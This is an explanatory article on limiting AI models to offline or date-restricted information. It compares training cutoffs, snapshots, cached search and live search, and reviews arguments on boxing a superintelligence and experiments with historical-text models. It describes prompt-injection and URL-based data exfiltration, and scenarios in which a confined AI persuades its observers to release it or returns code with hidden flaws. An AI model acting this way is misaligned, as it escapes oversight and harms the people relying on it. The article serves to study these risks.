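# Restricting an AI system to offline or dated information: effects on safety and usefulness

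## What it means to limit a model to offline or dated information

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge amount of text during training and reads more while it works, such as the user's messages, files, search results and web pages. Developers and their customers can restrict either source. Some train the model only on text from before a chosen date. Others let it search only stored copies of web pages, or cut its connection to the internet altogether. Their reasons include privacy, security and fair testing, since a model can't be properly tested on predicting an event it has already read about. The usual drawback is that the model answers from outdated information.

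Keeping a system offline and limiting it to dated information are separate restrictions, though people often treat them as one. The first limits what the system can send or do, and the second limits what it can know.

### One request, four set-ups

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant on 20 November 2026 whether agent-framework is safe to install. Agent-framework is Microsoft's free toolkit for building AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Programmers download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python code. Three days earlier, an attacker had published two versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, that steal passwords and access keys, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The theft begins when Python starts, even if nobody uses the package, and the toolkit keeps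 working normally. A good answer would recommend version 1.26.0, which is clean, and say that any machine that installed either later version should be treated as compromised. That answer depends on information only three days old.

A model that answers from training alone is limited by its training cutoff, the date after which its training data include little or no text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that date as 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Neither model can have learned in training about an attack in November. Either would have to judge the package by its maker and earlier reputation, and Microsoft's name would count in its favour.

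A published cutoff is also imprecise. Anthropic gives two dates for some models. For example, the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 run to July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) introduces the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source ends. In its example, a person wants tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists three cutoff dates for each model: the one the developer gives, the one in the model's own output, and the one the researchers infer from testing.

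Retrieval means fetching documents while a model works, so that it can read them before answering. The simplest source is a snapshot, a stored copy of documents or web pages from a certain time that is not updated afterwards. Suppose the programmer's company copied PyPI and the main security bulletins on 16 November. That copy contains neither the bad versions nor any warning about them, so the assistant finds nothing wrong. Its answer reflects staleness, the gap between a stored source's contents and what is true now. The staleness does no harm in this case if the programmer also installs from the copy, because it contains only clean versions.

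A frozen copy also preserves any mistakes present when it was made. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing malware* reports that PyPI took 31 minutes to quarantine the first bad version and removed the second about eight minutes after it appeared. A company that made its copy during that first half hour would still have the credential stealer after PyPI had taken it down. After a similar attack in March 2026 on Axios, a JavaScript library, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised organisations in *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) to check their own package stores for infected versions.

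In cached search, the model retrieves copies of pages that a provider has already stored, without contacting the original site. Unlike the contents of a snapshot, these copies need not share one date, because the provider may refresh them. ChatGPT's offline web search, which OpenAI sometimes supplies as part of a stricter configuration called Lockdown Mode, works this way. In the agent-framework case, the assistant can find the warning if the provider's crawler (the program that collects pages) has visited a security news site since the attack. Otherwise, it may find only older pages that recommend the toolkit, and the programmer may have no way to tell which happened. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that freshness varies from page to page and that results may not show when the provider stored them. It promises no refresh schedule for any particular address.

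Live search retrieves information from outside search engines or websites when a request is made. On 20 November it gives the assistant its best chance of finding a warning, because the reports are out. On 17 November, in the half hour before PyPI acted, it would probably have found no warning either, because hardly anyone knew.

Live search also lets an AI system send data out. To open a web page, the system must send an outbound request, meaning a message to an outside computer. The request includes the page's address, which can itself contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attacker's web address that ends in a slot for private information. If a model fills the slot with, say, the user's email address and loads the page, the attacker can read the email address in the site's logs. The user may see nothing, because the page can load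 in the background, as with an embedded image. Sending private data to an outside party without authorization is called exfiltration.

Attackers commonly try to cause this by prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model reads to make the model follow their instructions. For example, a package's description page could include instructions for AI assistants to call the package safe and to load a certain address with the programmer's access key attached. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduces an example from OpenAI's documentation in which the planted text is a bug report with a short command for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to run, supposedly to reproduce an error. The command posts the project's latest code change to an outside website.

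The four set-ups compare as follows, for a model with no tools beyond the one in each row.

| Set-up | What it lets in | What it lets out | How old the information may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | The user's own messages and files | The answer | As old as the training cutoff or older: months, sometimes years |
| Frozen snapshot | Documents that someone stored in advance | The answer; queries stay with whoever holds the copy | As old as the copy or older, and ageing every day |
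| Cached search | Any page the provider has stored, hostile ones included | The answer, plus queries to the provider; nothing to the original site | Different for each page, often with no date shown |
| Live search | Any page the search can reach | The answer, plus queries and page requests to outside sites | Current where the page is current; the model's own knowledge stays as old as before |

In every row, "offline" describes what the model can reach from where it runs. The user's question still crosses the internet if the model runs on a provider's computers, as ChatGPT does.

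### Why offline and dated are independent

An isolated machine can hold current information if someone copies that morning's newspapers onto it before disconnecting it. Some commercial services come close to this. By default, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, answers searches from a web index inside its own network, and the request data stay there. Yet the sample answer in AWS's *Web Search*, dated 30 July 2026, lists product launches from that month and cites posts from 13 and 20 July. AWS calls the index a snapshot, but "cached search" is a better description because a fixed copy couldn't stay this current.

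The reverse combination is just as easy to set up. OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and still documents how to use the model with web search. Anyone who does so in November 2026 has an agent that can read current security bulletins but whose built-in knowledge ends more than two years earlier. The old cutoff still matters because, in many such products, the model determines whether a question calls for a search. A model trained on plenty of older text about a package may answer without searching.

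A system can also be both dated and online if it searches through a date filter, a setting meant to return only pages from before a chosen date. Suppose a researcher sets the filter to 16 November to test whether an assistant could have spotted something suspicious about agent-framework before the attack. The assistant still sends outbound requests, so the filter does nothing for privacy. The filter may also let in later information. If it goes by the original publication date, it can return a page first published in 2025 that includes a warning its owner added last week. Information from after the chosen date that reaches a model despite the restriction is called temporal leakage, and auditors have to measure how often it occurs.

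Network isolation is a technical barrier that stops a system from exchanging data with the internet. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a model can run programs without reaching other systems. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes both. On a programmer's own machine, the operating system confines the agent, typically to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install the software the project needs. Passwords and keys are present during setup, but the system removes them before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the customer chooses otherwise.

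The order of those steps matters for the programmer's question. If setup had fetched version 1.26.1 during the half hour it was on PyPI, and Python had started again before setup ended, the stealer would have run while it had both secrets to take and a connection to send them over. The isolation that came afterwards would have been too late to stop it, even if it worked perfectly.

A search setting also doesn't isolate a system from the network. Codex customers control web search separately from network access for the programs the agent runs, so an agent limited to cached search can still have an open connection. Defaults vary even within OpenAI. Codex uses cached search by default, while the company's *Web search* guide for people who build their own agents gives live search as the default. The effect of a setting also depends on the software behind it. OpenAI warns that an older version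 of its search tool ignores the cache-only setting and behaves as if live access were on. AWS has a setting of the same name, but turning on live access there currently changes nothing because every search still goes to the stored index.

Used deliberately, each restriction can protect against something the other misses. CISA's advice after the Axios attack included a setting that installs only packages at least seven days old, a dated restriction with no offline element. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the maintainer's timeline, in which the first malicious version went up at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and came down at 03:15. A seven-day wait would have kept out that version and both bad releases of agent-framework. The wait works because other people find the problem in the meantime, but it also delays urgent security fixes by seven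 days. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, speaking to Help Net Security, recommended combining an internal store of approved package versions with a block on outbound connections to anything off an approved list. The store makes it less likely that bad code gets in, and the block prevents such code from sending out what it finds.

### The three dangers

People who restrict a model's information are usually trying to reduce one of three dangers, and it helps to know which.

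Harmful text may reach the model, including prompt injections and plain falsehoods, such as a fake review that vouches for a bad package. Stored copies reduce this danger because an attacker has to get the text into the store beforehand and can't tailor it to a particular visitor. They don't eliminate it, and OpenAI tells customers to treat cached results as untrusted too.

A model may leak private data or take harmful actions outside the system. Keeping it offline guards against this, but limiting it to dated information barely helps, because a model whose training stopped in 2023 can send a stolen key as well as a newer model can.

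The model may also use what it knows in ways nobody intended. It might recognise a test from a description it read in training and behave differently. It might know how its operators monitor it, or use its knowledge of a software flaw in an attack. Taking the model offline does not remove this knowledge. Developers can try to keep it out by training the model only on text from before a certain date, or by removing certain subjects from the training text, but whether either works depends on how much a capable model can infer from what remains.

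Protection against one of these dangers is poor evidence of protection against the others. For example, OpenAI's safeguard for links lets an agent open a web address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address in public, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI claims only that this protects against quiet leaks through the address. The page itself may still contain false information or planted instructions.

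### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can identify what a restriction would have to achieve to contain a capable system, and which ways around it are possible in principle. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models get around a restriction in these ways. In training experiments, researchers withhold text from a model by date or subject, then test what the model can still do or work out. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on unintended use of knowledge, but training is expensive, so researchers often have to use models much smaller than commercial ones.

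Audits of date-restricted search test only whether a "before this date" setting keeps out later information, so they provide little evidence about security. Performance comparisons measure the loss in usefulness. Researchers ask a model the same questions with current sources and with old or fixed ones, then compare the number of correct answers. The difference depends heavily on the questions, because the height of a mountain changes less often than the safety of a software package.

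In security tests for hostile text and leaks, researchers plant instructions in web pages and record how often a model follows them. A low score means that most of the attacks the testers tried failed, but a determined attacker may think of others. Product documentation shows what a company has built and what it declines to promise, but seldom how well the product works. Incident investigations show that a failure happened in real use and, if done well, why. They can't show how often failures happen, because uses without failures aren't reported.

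## Arguments about whether withholding information can contain a capable system

A system with no network connection can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Some writers on AI safety have therefore proposed limiting what a system knows as well as what it can reach, so that it would have no idea how to exploit those people or anything else. The case has three premises:

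1. A harmful plan needs certain facts, such as which promises people tend to believe or how a particular operating system stores passwords.
2. The system's permitted sources lack those facts.
3. The system can't work them out from what it does have.

If all three hold, the system can't form the plan, so nobody needs to find out whether it would want to. If any fails, the restriction no longer guarantees this, though it may still slow the system down or make harm less likely.

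How well the premises hold depends on the source of information, and three examples cover most of the range. The first is a self-contained simulated world with its own physics and no facts about people. The second is a technical library of textbooks and manuals on mathematics, chemistry, engineering and programming. The third is an offline copy of the whole public web from a certain date.

### What a harmful plan requires

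A system could escape by persuading an operator to open a network connection, which takes some knowledge of people, or by using a software flaw to break out of its sandbox, which takes knowledge of the software and perhaps none of people. A system trained in the simulated world would have neither kind of knowledge. The library would supply the software knowledge, and the web copy would supply both.

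The argument for withholding information applies only to harm that a system has to work out how to cause. A system can also cause harm by mistake. An agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones, and it is more likely to do so when it knows less.

A plan can include steps to find missing information. For example, a system that doesn't know which of its operators is careless could ask each of them a harmless question and compare the replies. A missing fact blocks a plan only if the system has no way of getting it, so an old training cutoff does little to contain a model that still has live search.

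### What the permitted sources already contain

The simulated world comes closest to lacking the dangerous facts, provided its builders are careful. The technical library contains more of them than it seems to, because technical writing includes a lot of evidence about people even when there are no psychology books. Textbooks describe the mistakes students make, and safety rules show what injures a human body and which precautions workers skip. Programming manuals also explain passwords, permissions and network protocols in detail.

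The web copy contains nearly everything a manipulator or hacker might study. It includes research on persuasion, accounts of successful frauds, millions of arguments with the replies to them, and published descriptions of software flaws, often with code that exploits them. Freezing the copy on 16 November 2026 excludes only later information, such as the next day's attack on agent-framework, a new employee's name or a security fix released in December.

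Gaps in a dated copy of information can hinder some attacks. A system relying on the copy might try to exploit a flaw that its target has since repaired, and the older the copy, the more often that would happen. But many computers go unrepaired for years, and people remain susceptible to flattery.

A cutoff date excludes a whole subject only if it falls before the subject existed. Researchers have trained models on historical text alone. Text from before 1930 contains nothing about modern software, but it contains plenty about blackmail and fraud.

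Users also give the system facts. A programmer who asks whether agent-framework is safe has told the system that someone at the company writes Python and is about to install a Microsoft toolkit. A system that remembered thousands of such questions would learn a lot about the people asking them. The premise that the sources lack dangerous facts therefore has to be true of every question and reaction the system receives, as well as the documents chosen for it.

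### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers considered how far developers could contain a system much more intelligent than any human. The paper is about the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI systems design more capable successors, which then design still more capable ones. Chalmers called the ideal form of containment a "leakproof singularity".

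Chalmers warns that a robot sharing our physical environment could compete with people for space and energy, or injure them. He suggests creating the first advanced systems in virtual worlds instead, where they could act freely without acting directly on ours. The rules of such a world would prevent any action inside it from opening a way out. Developers could watch a system in many environments before deciding whether to trust it.

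A system confined to a simulation might be able to escape by influencing its developers, even if the software has no flaws. Developers must observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and what they see affects what they think and do. They will presumably also have kept some means of giving the system internet access or a robot body, since many of its benefits depend on this.

A system that can talk to its observers could try to persuade them to release it. Chalmers imagines it describing the diseases it could cure and the people who will die in the coming months if it stays confined. A superintelligence wouldn't need to talk, because given human texts, it could model much of our psychology and then behave, within its own world, in ways that would lead an observer to release it.

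Chalmers concludes that developers would have to stop information leaking in as well as out. They shouldn't communicate with the system, give it information about humanity, or leave quirks in the simulated world that could reveal something about its designer. Even then, a superintelligence might notice hints that its designers had missed, or prepare for various sorts of designer in case one existed. He therefore calls the leakproof ideal unattainable and says that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

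He had been more hopeful a year earlier. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (exits, named after the pill in *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slowly. It also includes the condition that the simulated systems must not be able to tell how the people watching them react. By 2010 he called for minimising external input rather than forbidding it.

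That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose developers run a hundred simulations, delete the ones that worry them and build on the rest. The developers have sent no messages into the simulations, but their preferences have influenced which systems survive. If they can't tell a benign system from one that merely looks benign, they will keep both.

Chalmers's points about observation apply to any system. People have to look at the output to use it, and they decide what happens next. His argument that a possible exit makes escape nearly certain is weaker. It assumes that some message or behaviour would persuade the observers and that a superintelligence would find it. That is plausible in a long conversation with one sympathetic researcher, but less so if the system can only answer yes or no to people who have no authority to release it. Chalmers cites experiments by the AI theorist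 Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a person played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into letting it out. These are relevant to how persuadable people are, but they involved direct conversation, so they can't show what a system could achieve without that kind of exchange.

Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds, because less capable systems would arrive before superintelligence. While systems are around or somewhat above human level, he thinks it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe them without handing over control. The method wouldn't be foolproof, but he considers it almost certainly safer than starting with robots. The computation needed to run a simulation also limits how fast the systems inside it can think and improve, which gives developers more time.

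It is less clear what developers could do if the systems turned out badly. Chalmers thinks deleting the simulation might be unacceptable if the systems in it were conscious, so he suggests leaving them isolated or slowing the simulation down. For systems that turn out well, he would relax the restrictions in stages, allowing limited communication first and access to the physical world and their own code later. Each stage would reduce the systems' ignorance, and with it some of the developers' protection.

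### Useful answers and knowledge of people

Researchers could study a system confined as strictly as Chalmers describes, but they could not put it to practical use. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom looked at a more practical design, the oracle AI, which only answers questions. One way to control it is what they call epistemic capability control, which restricts what the system knows, for instance by keeping it in a virtual world.

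Withholding knowledge about people would make a system less useful, because the most valuable questions are often about them. Suppose a finance ministry asks how households would respond to a new fuel tax. A good answer depends on what people fear, whom they trust and how they react when a neighbour starts to complain. Much of this knowledge also applies to ministers, so the system could predict how they would respond to each possible wording of its answer and choose one that served a purpose other than informing them. Withholding the knowledge that makes this possible would also ruin the answer about the tax.

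Withholding information about people is more practical when a system answers only narrow technical questions. Whether a certain alloy will crack at 600 degrees depends on metallurgy, so the system can answer without ever having read about human beings. An engineer can also check the answer by heating a sample, which is easier than checking a forecast of public opinion before a ministry acts on it.

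Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an extreme case in which a confined system tells people only whether a theorem they chose in advance has a proof in standard set theory. The article suggests that this might be safe. The answer is a single yes or no about a subject that has nothing to do with people. But the article adds that nobody knows how to save the world with such answers. More generally, it argues that a channel too narrow for manipulating the operators may also be too narrow to change anything important.

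Most organisations want something more modest than saving the world, and a system that reliably checked proofs or alloys would be worth paying for. The dilemma is most severe for people who hope to use a confined superintelligence to settle the largest political and social questions, because those questions require the most knowledge of people.

Withholding information about psychology doesn't stop a system from misusing technical knowledge. If someone asks it for a computer program, it can return one with a hidden flaw, using what it learned from the programming manuals in its technical library. The user has to rely on inspecting the code, which is harder than testing a piece of metal by heating it.

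Restricting an assistant's subjects and restricting the date of its information have separate effects. An assistant that knew nothing about persuasion could still answer the programmer's question about whether agent-framework version 1.26.1 is safe, but not if its information stopped on 16 November. The fuel tax is nearly the reverse case, since a web copy from the previous year would still contain most of what both the ministry and a manipulator need.

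Bostrom returned to the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he classes limits on information as "stunting", or deliberately reducing an AI's capabilities. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom warns that it is hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe and still keep it useful, and that a strong AI might infer a lot from very little information.

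A member of the reading group proposed filtering by subject, which would keep all program code away from the system, along with material on weapons, chip design and genetics. If the system ever reached the internet, it wouldn't know how computer networks are built, and the member guessed that even a moderately superintelligent system would need several weeks to learn hacking. Another member doubted that this was possible, because understanding structured instructions is probably part of general intelligence and the system might invent programming for itself. Even if the proposer's estimate is right, a delay of several weeks helps only if somebody notices the escape and can respond. The filter would also leave the system unable to help programmers, since it would never have seen program code.

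### How much a system could work out for itself

Chalmers and Bostrom both assume that a sufficiently capable system could recover much of the information people had withheld from it. The best-known argument for this is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern that carries a message. Earth receives roughly half a megabyte of data over about a month and a half, and then the flickering stops for ten years.

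Scientists work out that the message is a picture, probably a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The next picture supports this guess and rules out the main rival theory. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect, though they still don't fully know the physics of the senders' universe. Much later, the pictures show tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity their word for "rock". People infer that the senders are not very bright, and that our universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computers. They study the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and take over. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion of our years.

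Humanity is meant to stand for a confined AI, and the aliens for its keepers. In the commentary, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's simpler theory at that point. He adds that it might guess general relativity from one frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

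Yudkowsky's standard for what is possible is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. Shorter programs start with more weight, so an *n*-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and each observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. He accepts that this sets a limit, because one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Bringing an *n*-bit theory from its starting probability to even odds should therefore take about *n* bits of relevant data.

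That limit is generous. In a later online discussion, one defender of Yudkowsky's claim guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) and put the data in a few images at a couple of megabytes (about 16 million bits). On those figures, the images contain about two thousand times as much data as the theory requires.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains little more information than one from a toy camera. Yudkowsky's account allows for this, since he says an observer can't learn about a quantity from a bit that isn't correlated with it. They disagree about how much a picture of an apple reveals about the laws that govern it.

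According to titotal, a few webcam frames of a falling apple reveal very little, because so many theories predict the same frames. The apple could speed up as it falls because masses attract one another, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object outside the picture, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. An observer that had never heard of planets would have simpler explanations to choose from.

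Two falling apples would make things worse, since they would drop side by side with no visible pull towards each other. For apples of 100 grams held half a metre apart, titotal puts the attraction at about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. In ten seconds, the attraction alone would move each apple about a nanometre towards the other, which no webcam could detect. (titotal's own figure is a tenth of that because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) The physicist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

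General relativity is further out of reach. The observations that favoured it over Newton's theory were a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit and a tiny bending of starlight near the sun, measured during an eclipse. Neither effect would be detectable in a video of an apple. titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass pictured in the essay are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

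Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a decent probability, but acknowledges that other readings are possible. Considering a theory is much easier than giving it a decent probability, because a mind that lists every simple theory will list the correct one along with a vast number of others. But to use the correct theory in a plan, it has to know which one to trust.

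Commenters who sided with Yudkowsky answered that favoring simpler hypotheses would narrow the possibilities considerably. One argued that titotal had confused ease of calculation with length of description. Newton's equations are easier to calculate with, but Einstein's law doesn't necessarily take more bits to state. To a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved space, the commenter argued, general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, and both would remain candidates until an observation distinguished them. Others said that titotal was imagining a clever human, when the argument should start from an ideal reasoner with enormous computing power. Such a reasoner could compare far more hypotheses than any person and notice faint regularities in shadows, reflections and lens distortions.

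titotal's answer was that general relativity might well look simpler to someone who already knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism and the experiments on the speed of light. Three frames of an apple supply none of that. Another commenter pointed out that a theory of the video has to describe more than gravity. It must also account for the camera, the planet and the existence of apples, and all that takes many more bits than the physical law. An ideal reasoner might then prefer a more complicated law that needed less explanation of everything else. The first commenter on simplicity, for their part, declined to defend the three-frame claim, calling it irrelevant to anything that mattered.

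The assumption of unlimited computation is the weakest part of the case as applied to systems anyone could build. No computer can fully run Solomonoff induction, which requires working through infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how high the upper limit on inference is. When another participant asked whether anyone had found a practical approximation to such a reasoner, its defender didn't know of one and was unsure it was the right thing to approximate. The story also assumes a great deal of computation, since it gives its humans half a billion years to think.

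*Contest An Alien Message*, a 2022 challenge inspired by the story, provides a little evidence about what finite minds can infer. Readers received an unexplained file and had two weeks to work out what had produced it. They identified the program in two days. One participant objected that the file used a trivial encoding, a plain series of numbers in a standard binary format, and that somebody had made it to be decoded, as the aliens did in the story. The result shows that ordinary people can recover a simple process from its output alone, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could decode a file produced without a reader in mind.

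Yudkowsky does establish that people are poor judges of what can be inferred from a body of data. If an operator searches the permitted documents for a dangerous fact and doesn't find it, a system might still be able to infer it from them. titotal establishes that a system can't work out some facts however long it thinks, because the available data fit too many alternatives. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) supports titotal's point with a mathematical model of an agent that learns by Bayesian updating. If the agent improves only its own reasoning, it soon meets limits on how well it can predict its surroundings, and the paper directs attention to who has access to data. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* likewise argues that some domains have limits that no amount of intelligence would overcome.

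The AI that each writer imagines watching through a webcam has little in common with a language model. titotal says this too, adding that no real system would be so constrained. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to Yudkowsky, argues that a mind has to build its inferences step by step and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. That would slow a superintelligence that starts from nothing, but a model trained on a technical library can reuse centuries of other people's results, including general relativity.

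How easily such a model can recover a missing fact depends on how closely that fact is tied to the ones it has. If someone removed every page on a particular chemical reaction, a capable model might reconstruct it from general chemistry. It might also infer human psychology, because almost everything people write contains traces of it. The simulated world in Yudkowsky's story offers far fewer traces of the aliens' psychology. An early reader of the story remarked that a video of a falling rock could come from any number of species, so it could reveal little about the psychology of the one that filmed it. In the story, humanity learns how the aliens think only after the aliens start trying to communicate.

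At the other extreme, a randomly generated password has no connection with anything in the library, so even a superintelligence could only guess it. Recent events are mostly closer to the password than to the chemical reaction. A model could infer from the attack on Axios in March 2026 that someone would probably tamper with another popular package soon. But it could not have learned from anything published by 16 November that the package would be agent-framework or that the bad versions would be 1.26.1 and 1.26.2.

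A recent cutoff date effectively withholds facts that a system can't work out, but few plans for manipulating people depend on recent news. The general knowledge such plans use is older than any recent cutoff, and a system could reconstruct part of it even if someone tried to remove it.

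## Training experiments that withhold facts by date or by subject

If a model already has a fact, researchers can't test whether it would have worked the fact out. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier year doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a modern model told to answer as if it were the summer of 1929 may well advise caution about buying shares because of the October crash, without mentioning the crash. Researchers who want a model that lacks a fact therefore train one from scratch on text that leaves it out.

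### How later facts got into talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the best-known model of this kind, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. The developers chose this cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published through 1930.

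Old text is hard to sort by date because a library catalogue may give the wrong year, and a later edition of a book can include new passages. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book that gains a new preface in a 1960 edition. The talkie team therefore built a classifier to detect anachronistic word sequences in each document and used it to filter the corpus.

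Modern facts can also enter the training data through transcription. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all the text had to come from scanned paper. Conventional scanning software garbles a lot of it. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on this software's output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer AI-based transcription is more accurate, but the team found that it tends to invent modern facts and insert them into the old pages. They are now developing their own transcription system for historical text.

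Training the raw model to hold a conversation introduced more modern influence. The team first converted old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias into pairs of instructions and responses. But they then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during further training, and finished with synthetic conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the judging stage, an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie answered in listicles.

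talkie still learned some later history. When asked who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws, but gave the wrong year for two of them. The 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when someone asked it whether a second world war was coming, it answered that this was unlikely because the madness of 1914–1918 had passed. A single answer that seems ignorant of a fact is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

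Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie more systematically, alongside their own TypewriterLM and several other historical models. They described events from 1700 to 2025 and asked each model to explain what had happened and give the year. Their strict standard required the right year and some correct information not in the question, while their relaxed standard did not require the year.

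| Model, after instruction training | Parameters | Text ends | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger training set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

A low score in the last column can mean either clean data or poor recall, because a model that fails on most events before its cutoff would also fail on most leaked events. The two columns before it show that these models recall little of what they were supposed to learn. Before its conversational training, talkie recalled only 2.9% of earlier events under the strict standard and 0.3% of later ones under the relaxed standard. Both figures rose afterwards. The training may have made existing knowledge easier to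 draw out, or Claude may have contributed some of the knowledge.

Luo and colleagues could trace two of TypewriterLM's leaks because they had the corpus. The model's training text was meant to end in 1913, but its answers included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records dated some journals by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be misdated as Victorian. Outsiders could not trace talkie's leaks this way at its launch, because the team had released the model freely but not its training text, as Willison (2026) observed in a blog note also called *Introducing talkie*.

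Such errors matter for any stored collection limited by date. A company that builds a snapshot from documents labelled "before 16 November" depends on those labels being correct, and here some were wrong even for paper books in a university library. Web pages are easier to alter after publication, which is why search filters also let through later information.

### What talkie lost

The talkie team trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation, to separate the effect of old text from that of a small model. The twin did better on average. The gap was large on knowledge questions, but roughly halved when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the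 remaining difference.

The style of a test's wording also affects scores. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues removed the questions that required modern knowledge, then had an AI model rewrite some of the rest in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54%, while talkie went from 51.2% to 52.3%. Most of the modern model's lead on this test came from familiarity with modern English.

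Even for questions about a year in talkie's own period, such as 1890, a large current model would usually do better than talkie, provided that knowledge of later events does no harm. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that recent reasoning models scored above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-blank tasks, where talkie struggled. However, talkie beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, though it was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade.

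The programming test is more relevant to containment because it measures whether a model can learn a subject that is entirely missing from its training. The researchers showed vintage models of several sizes a few short programs in Python, a language first released in 1991, then gave them problems from a standard programming test. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 100 attempts worked.

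The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, which had read plenty of code, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct solutions were single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that disguises a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, but with 100 attempts allowed, a one-character change could also be luck. At this size, leaving out computing nearly removed programming ability. Because the models improved with scale, the same omission might not have that effect on a much larger model.

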